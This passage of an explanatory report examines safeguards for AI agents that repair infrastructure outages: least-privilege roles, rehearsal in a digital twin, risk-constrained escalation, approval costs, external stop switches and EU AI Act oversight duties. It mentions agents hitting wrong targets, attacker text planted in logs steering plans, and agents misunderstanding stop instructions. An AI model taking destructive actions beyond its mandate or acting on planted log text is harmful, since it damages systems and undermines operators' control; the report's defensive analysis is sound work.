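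Researchers also give similar actions very different reversibility scores. Draining a component means letting it finish its current work while sending it nothing new. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives draining a score of 0.20, but Dai and colleagues' software gave it 0.88 in one incident. The two operations may not be identical, and the second score is specific to that incident. Even so, a team should check such scores against its own records of what engineers managed to undo.

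### Separate permissions to read and to change

Diagnosis mostly requires reading data, so an agent can investigate every alert without permission to delete anything. If the Financial Times's sources are right about the Cost Explorer outage, a read-only role would have prevented it. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether an AI system needs a given tool, then granting only the permissions the task requires.

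*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a team of agents. The Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands. The Probe runs read-only commands, such as fetching logs. The Executor makes changes, but only with commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. A fourth agent, the Compressor, summarises the results, and the Observer sees only these summaries.

Using the small open model Qwen3-14B, AOI solved 66.3 percent of 86 AIOpsLab tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 41.9 percent for STRATUS using the same model. The average success rate of a single run was 38.6 percent for AOI and 22.1 percent for STRATUS. The single-run rate matters more to an operator because a live system doesn't return to its starting state after a failed attempt.

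Only 13 of the tasks required a repair. On those, AOI averaged 23.1 percent, or three tasks out of 13, and STRATUS averaged two. Yang and colleagues think the separation helped because it stopped agents from attempting repairs before finishing the diagnosis. That is plausible, but AOI also handles memory differently from STRATUS and summarises its evidence, so the comparison can't show how much the separation contributed. The scores also count solved tasks but don't measure any damage the agents caused.

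Separate permissions don't stop an agent from using an approved command on the wrong target. If restarts are approved, the Executor can restart a healthy database because the Observer misread a summary. Text that an attacker planted in a log may also remain in the summary and influence the plan. The list of approved commands may also lack one needed to fix an unfamiliar fault.

### Rehearsal in a copy of the system

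Cai and colleagues built GuardedAct, which tries out each repair on a simplified copy of the system, called a digital twin, before it touches the real one:

1. A language model proposes repairs of five types: restarting a component, draining it, moving traffic, limiting requests, or returning to an earlier configuration.
2. The digital twin replays the last five minutes of telemetry, applies a proposed repair, and simulates its effects for 60 seconds.
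3. GuardedAct estimates the blast radius from how long each nearby service would be much slower or produce many more errors, giving busier services more weight.
4. It calculates a score called rollback confidence. If the score is at least 0.6, it carries out the repair. Otherwise it asks a person.

The score is:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the predicted blast radius of this repair, B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is the reversibility of this type of repair.

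Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into DeathStarBench, a test application that imitates a social network, and ran 100 trials of each.

| | Language model alone | Fixed runbook | Five repair types, no rehearsal | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
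| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

Restricting the language model to five types of repair produced more than half of the reduction in damage, from 25.6 to 14.2 percent, and is much cheaper than maintaining a digital twin. Rehearsal added about eight seconds per action.

The recovery times probably leave out most of the time that human review would take. GuardedAct sent more than a third of its actions to a person, yet recovery took about a minute on average. If a real engineer had taken six minutes to respond, many of these trials would have missed the five-minute limit.

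The formula also has two odd consequences. Returning to an earlier configuration has a reversibility of 0.90, so its score can never fall below 0.90, and GuardedAct will always do it without human approval, even if the rehearsal predicts severe damage. A restart has a reversibility of 0.10. If it is the only repair proposed, B equals B_max and the score is 0.10, so GuardedAct refers it to a person even if the rehearsal predicts almost no damage. An absolute limit on the predicted blast radius would fix both problems.

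Operators can change the 0.6 threshold. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12 percent to below 2 percent, but recovery fell from 94 to 65 percent and the share of actions sent to people rose from 5 to 80 percent.

A rehearsal can reveal only the problems that the copy reproduces. Deleting the change records that a disconnected standby still needs would look safe in a 60-second simulation, because it causes no delays or errors in that time. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service can also pass if it looks harmless. Their test system ran 30 small units of software, whereas DynamoDB's regional endpoint alone has hundreds of load balancers.

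### Deciding whether to act at all

Sometimes the best repair available is worse than none. Dai and colleagues therefore treat remediation as a choice among four options: carry out a repair, gather more evidence, escalate to a person, or deliberately do nothing. The responder earns one point for resolving an incident, nothing for a partial fix or an escalation, and loses points if its repair fails or makes things worse. The operator separately limits how often such false repairs may happen. The responder looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

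maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

sₜ is the state of the system at step t, as reported by telemetry, and aₜ is the option the responder chooses. r is the points earned, and c is 1 for a false repair and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many incidents when the responder follows π, γ gives later steps less weight, and ε is the operator's limit. The responder should resolve as many incidents as it can while keeping false repairs, on average, within that limit.

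A limit on average risk can still allow individual risks that an operator might not accept. If ε is 10 percent, a responder that escalates half of its incidents could take a 20 percent risk on each of the others and still meet the limit. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second check, which rejects any repair whose blast radius, irreversibility or uncertainty is too high. They measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of five separately trained models differ, much as Luo and colleagues did for cooling.

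The formula also gives the same weight to a false repair that slows one page and one that destroys a database. To keep expected harm under a limit, an operator would have to measure c in something like dollars of damage.

In one test incident, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook prescribed a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and spread to six other services. The new system scored the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, just above the limit of 0.55, and rejected it. It drained connections instead, and the service recovered in 52 seconds.

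Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a ticket-booking application with 41 services, running on three machines. They injected 11 kinds of fault and gave the system 12 possible repairs. The system learned from the records of a simulated operator who made some mistakes.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Decisions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
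| Language model without risk checks | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| New system, 20% limit | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| New system, 10% limit | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| New system, 5% limit | 80.3% | 7.8% | 48.2% |

The system exceeded its limit at both stricter settings. Dai and colleagues say their method gives no formal guarantee, because it assumes the training records cover the situations the system will meet, which nobody can verify. The resolved incidents also include those that a person fixed after an escalation.

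Much of the improvement may come from acting less often. If the false-repair rate is a share of all decisions, as in the formula, passing decisions to a person at random would lower the runbook's rate too. Escalating 36.5 percent of them would lower it from 18.3 to 11.6 percent, almost the same as the new system's 11.2 percent. The new system does better than random escalation at the 5 percent limit (7.8 against 9.5 percent) but slightly worse at the 20 percent limit. It beat other learned methods when all of them escalated about 34 percent of decisions, with a rate of 11.4 percent against 13.8 to 14.8 percent.

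The system escalates fewer decisions to the on-call engineers when they are busy, which could be dangerous in a large outage. It escalates 27.8 percent of decisions at half of the maximum workload and only 2.8 percent at four-fifths. This means fewer interruptions on an ordinary busy day. But engineers are busiest during large outages, when diagnoses are also least reliable, and the system would then act alone almost every time. Doing nothing might be a better default in that case.

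### What approval costs

Suppose an outage costs $10,000 a minute and getting an engineer's approval for a repair takes six minutes, so waiting costs $60,000. If the agent acts without approval, it is wrong 3 percent of the time, and a wrong repair causes $5 million of damage. The expected damage is $150,000 per repair, so waiting for approval is cheaper.

Suppose a cap limits the damage from a wrong repair to $500,000, a tenth of the uncapped amount. The expected damage falls to $15,000, and automatic action becomes much cheaper than waiting.

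Both comparisons assume that the approver catches every error, but approvers who see mostly good proposals tend to trust them too much. The table shows what happens if they catch only some errors.

| Policy | Cost of waiting | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, no cap | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Approval that catches every error | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Approval that catches 70% of errors | $60,000 | $45,000 | $105,000 |
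| Approval that catches 30% of errors | $60,000 | $105,000 | $165,000 |
| Automatic, with cap | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

In general, approval is worth the wait if:

share of errors caught × error rate × damage per error > cost per minute × minutes of waiting

An approver costs $60,000 and, without a cap, must catch more than 40 percent of errors to save more than that. Even a perfect approver would save only $15,000 once the cap is in place.

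The cap can also slow down the 97 percent of repairs that are correct. If it delays each of them by more than about four and a half minutes, approval without a cap is again the better option, provided the approver catches every error.

A company also rarely knows its agent's error rate. Without a cap, automatic action is cheaper than perfect approval only if the error rate is below 1.2 percent, and the company would need to see about 250 correct repairs in a row to be 95 percent confident that it is. With the cap, the rate only has to be below 12 percent, and about 25 correct repairs in a row are enough. This makes it easier to check whether an agent is good enough, which matters because a new model may behave differently from the one the company tested.

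These figures suggest requiring approval only for actions whose damage nobody can limit, such as deleting data. Approvers would then see fewer requests and could check each one more carefully.

### A stop switch that works during the outage

Operators must be able to stop automation when other systems fail, so the stop switch needs its own network connection, login and address. AWS's monitoring and deployment tools lacked this kind of independence in December 2021.

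For an AI agent, the switch should revoke the agent's permissions from outside. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable, because it might be in the middle of a long command or misunderstand the instruction.

Another design gives the automation a permit that expires. The automation must renew the permit every five minutes with a service that operators control, and it stops if it can't. This keeps it from running unsupervised if the connection breaks, but an outage of the permit service would halt every automated repair at once. The design suits a clean-up routine that deletes old records, which can safely stop when it loses contact, but a program that isolates computers infected with ransomware should probably keep running.

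Stopping an automated response can itself cause harm. If an operator halts the failover script after it shuts off the primary but before it promotes the standby, neither machine accepts orders. The script should therefore finish or reverse its current step before it stops. A stop switch also doesn't undo what the automation has already done.

Stix and colleagues call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. For a stop switch, this means deciding in advance who may use it and under what conditions, which Knight Capital had not done. The independent connection and accounts cost money and need strong protection, because an attacker who reached the switch could turn off a company's automated defences.

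### Regular practice by hand

Using the stop switch is the only way a company can find out whether it works and whether its engineers can manage without the automation. Regular manual practice counteracts the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. It also reveals runbooks that no longer match the system.

Engineers can stay in practice by handling some of the routine faults themselves. Suppose automation fixes 1,000 faults a year in seconds, and a person needs 15 minutes for each. Passing one fault in 20 to the engineers adds about 12 hours of minor disruption a year. In a team of ten, each engineer gets only five faults a year, which is not much practice.

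Handling routine faults also doesn't prepare people for rare combinations of faults, so teams need to practice without the tools they normally depend on. For example, an exercise with no working Enactors would have better prepared AWS's operators for the October 2025 outage.

Such exercises take engineers away from other work, and running them on a live system can cause a real outage. Teams can reduce that risk by practising at quiet times and stopping as soon as customers notice anything.

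### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the Austrian regulator RTR, these systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording of the duty. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

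- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Article 14 covers most of operator control, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action of an infrastructure system or mention caps, rehearsal or manual practice.

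The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for safety components in critical infrastructure, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, it applies from 2 August 2028.

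The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency don't qualify.

Most of the automation in this report would probably fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from draft guidelines, on which the Commission opened a consultation in May 2026. In these examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but one that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets is not. Tools used only for cybersecurity are also excluded. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the high-risk category "a narrow gateway". An agent that restarts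 an online shop's servers would almost certainly fall outside that category.

For power grids, the draft classifies an AI system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that warns the control room of a coming outage if the warning is one of several precautions, on the grounds that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. That is true only if operators check the warning before they switch any loads.
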